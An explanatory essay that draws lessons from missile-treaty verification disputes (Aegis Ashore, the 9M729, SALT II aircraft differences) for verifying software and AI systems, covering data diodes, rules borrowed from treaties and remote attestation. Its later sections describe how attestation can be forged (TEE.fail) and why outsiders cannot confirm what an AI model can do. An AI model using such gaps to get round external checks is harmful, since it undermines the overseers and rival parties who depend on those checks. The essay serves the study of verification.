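The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, along with their launchers. It did not ban the same missiles on ships. In 2016 the United States opened an Aegis Ashore missile defense site in Romania and began building a second in Poland. The sites use a version of the Mk 41, the vertical launcher that holds both interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles on American warships.

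Russia argued that the United States had put a Tomahawk launcher on land. President Vladimir Putin said that changing the software would be enough to make the sites offensive, and that the host countries might not notice. Russia couldn't inspect the software, and the launch tubes' covers look the same whatever is underneath.

The United States replied that the sites lacked the software, fire-control hardware and support equipment needed to fire a Tomahawk. It also said the launcher on land differed from the one at sea, and that its agreements with Romania and Poland allowed only defensive use. Under the INF Treaty, once one launcher of a type had held or fired a banned missile, every launcher of that type counted as a launcher for that missile. The Aegis Ashore launcher had never held or fired one.

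Both governments could be right, because they were partly arguing about different things. The American reply concerned what the sites could do at the time, while Russia was also worried about how quickly the United States could change that.

The United States had a similar problem with a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's launch container and said the missile's range was less than 500 kilometers, but a container doesn't show how far a missile can fly. The American case relied on flight tests. According to US intelligence, Russia first flew the missile well beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for testing some other kinds of missile, and then flew it shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Either test might have looked permissible alone, but together they allowed Russia to develop a banned weapon. Russia denied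 the accusation.

On August 18, 2019, sixteen days after leaving the INF Treaty, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a ground-based Mk 41 launcher on San Nicolas Island, California, and the missile flew more than 500 kilometers. The Pentagon confirmed that the launcher was a Mk 41 but said that the system tested was not the same as Aegis Ashore, which it said could not fire a Tomahawk.

The test proved that a Mk 41 can launch a Tomahawk from land, so Russia's concern was technically plausible. It didn't prove that the Romanian site had the necessary software, wiring or missiles, or that the site had ever violated the treaty. Because the test used a launcher prepared for the purpose in California, it also didn't show how long engineers would need to convert a working site in Romania. The public evidence doesn't establish whether that would take days or months.

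In early 2022 the United States offered to discuss letting Russia confirm that there were no Tomahawks at either site, if Russia allowed similar checks at two of its own missile bases. Russia invaded Ukraine weeks later, and the two governments never agreed on inspections.

### Visible differences between aircraft

The negotiators of SALT II, a 1979 treaty limiting long-range bombers and missiles, tried to make permitted roles visible. (The United States never ratified the treaty, but both it and the Soviet Union said for several years that they would observe the main limits.) A bomber, a tanker that refuels other planes and a naval patrol plane can share one airframe. If every plane that looked like a bomber counted as one, a country would have to give up real bombers to keep its tankers.

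SALT II therefore relied on "functionally related observable differences", visible features that show whether an aircraft can perform a particular mission. The Soviet Union had 31 tankers based on its Myasishchev bomber. It could leave them out of its bomber total if it gave them visible features showing they couldn't do a bomber's job. A plane without bomb-bay doors, for example, can't drop bombs from inside its body, and refitting the doors would take long enough that a satellite could detect the work.

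A visible difference that has no function is much weaker evidence. The United States later added rounded fairings to the wings of B-52G bombers that carried cruise missiles, so that Soviet satellites could identify and count these bombers. The fairings played no part in launching the missiles. They worked as labels because the United States wanted to be believed and a bomber found carrying cruise missiles without them would have been embarrassing evidence of cheating.

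Observable differences must also stay visible. From 1973, American crews working on Minuteman missile silos covered them with shelters of about 2,700 square feet. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's documents show that the Soviets complained of concealment and later said the shelters made it harder to tell launchers for single-warhead missiles from launchers for multiple-warhead missiles. The United States said the shelters only kept out the weather. It cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979.

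### Applying these methods to software

A "defense only" setting is like the fairing on a B-52, because it shows outsiders the owner's intent without limiting what the program can do. A physical connection can impose a real limit, as a missing bomb bay does on a plane. Some networks use a data diode, a link with a light transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so data can't travel back. If a network monitor's only connection is the receiving end of a diode, it can't break into anyone's computer, whatever software it runs. An inspector can confirm this without reading the code.

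The inspector still has to visit the building, since a satellite can't see the cable. Someone could also add a second cable in minutes, so a single visit proves little about the following week. Seals and surprise visits would help with that. But a defense that blocks attackers or isolates computers can't work behind a diode, because it needs to send commands.

Limits on testing carry over less well to software. A missile test needs a range, a target and a launch that other countries can detect, whereas a company can run thousands of software tests overnight without outsiders detecting them. An AI model may also have a skill that its developer never tested. Outsiders would need access to the tests or to records they could trust, so they would depend on the owner much more than the Soviet Union depended on the United States.

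Two treaty rules would be easier to borrow. The "even once" rule could apply to software versions, so that if any copy breaks into an outside machine, everyone treats all copies of that version as able to do so. The 1978 rule on radars could be adapted to ban harmless actions that look too much like forbidden ones. For example, the owner of a network-defense agent might promise that it will never query outside machines, even for maintenance. Other companies could then treat any query from the agent as a violation without working out the query's purpose.

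### Remote attestation

A computer can also give an outsider evidence of which program it is running. Remote attestation uses a chip with a secret key that, if the chip works as intended, even the computer's owner can't extract:

1. As the computer starts, it takes a digital fingerprint of each piece of software before running it and stores the results in protected hardware.
2. The outsider sends a random number.
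3. The chip signs the number together with the fingerprints. Because the number is new, the owner can't reuse an old answer.
4. The outsider checks the signature using the chip maker's certificate and compares the fingerprints with those of the approved software.

Apple uses this method in Private Cloud Compute, which it introduced in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone sends a request only to servers that can prove they are running software listed in a public, tamper-evident log. Apple also publishes the software for researchers to examine, but it allowed itself up to 90 days after listing a version to publish it. During that time, a phone may accept software that no outside researcher has checked.

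Attestation proves which program is running, but not what it is for. If the approved program can attack other machines, the proof will remain valid during an attack. This is a particular problem for AI models, because a fingerprint shows that a model is unchanged but not what it can do. The fingerprint may also leave out instructions and data the program receives after it starts.

The owner may be able to cheat as well. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory, extracted secret keys and forged attestations for Intel's protected computing system. The attack requires physical access to the server. A customer who trusts a cloud company's guards may accept that risk, but a government checking a rival's weapon has to assume that the rival can open the machine.

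Attestation would have been hard to use at Aegis Ashore. Russia would have needed to examine secret American software and re-examine it after every update, trust the chip, and confirm that no other computer could control the launchers. Inspecting the launch tubes for Tomahawks would have been much simpler, and the United States offered to discuss roughly that in 2022. However, the result would have been reliable only until the next delivery of missiles.
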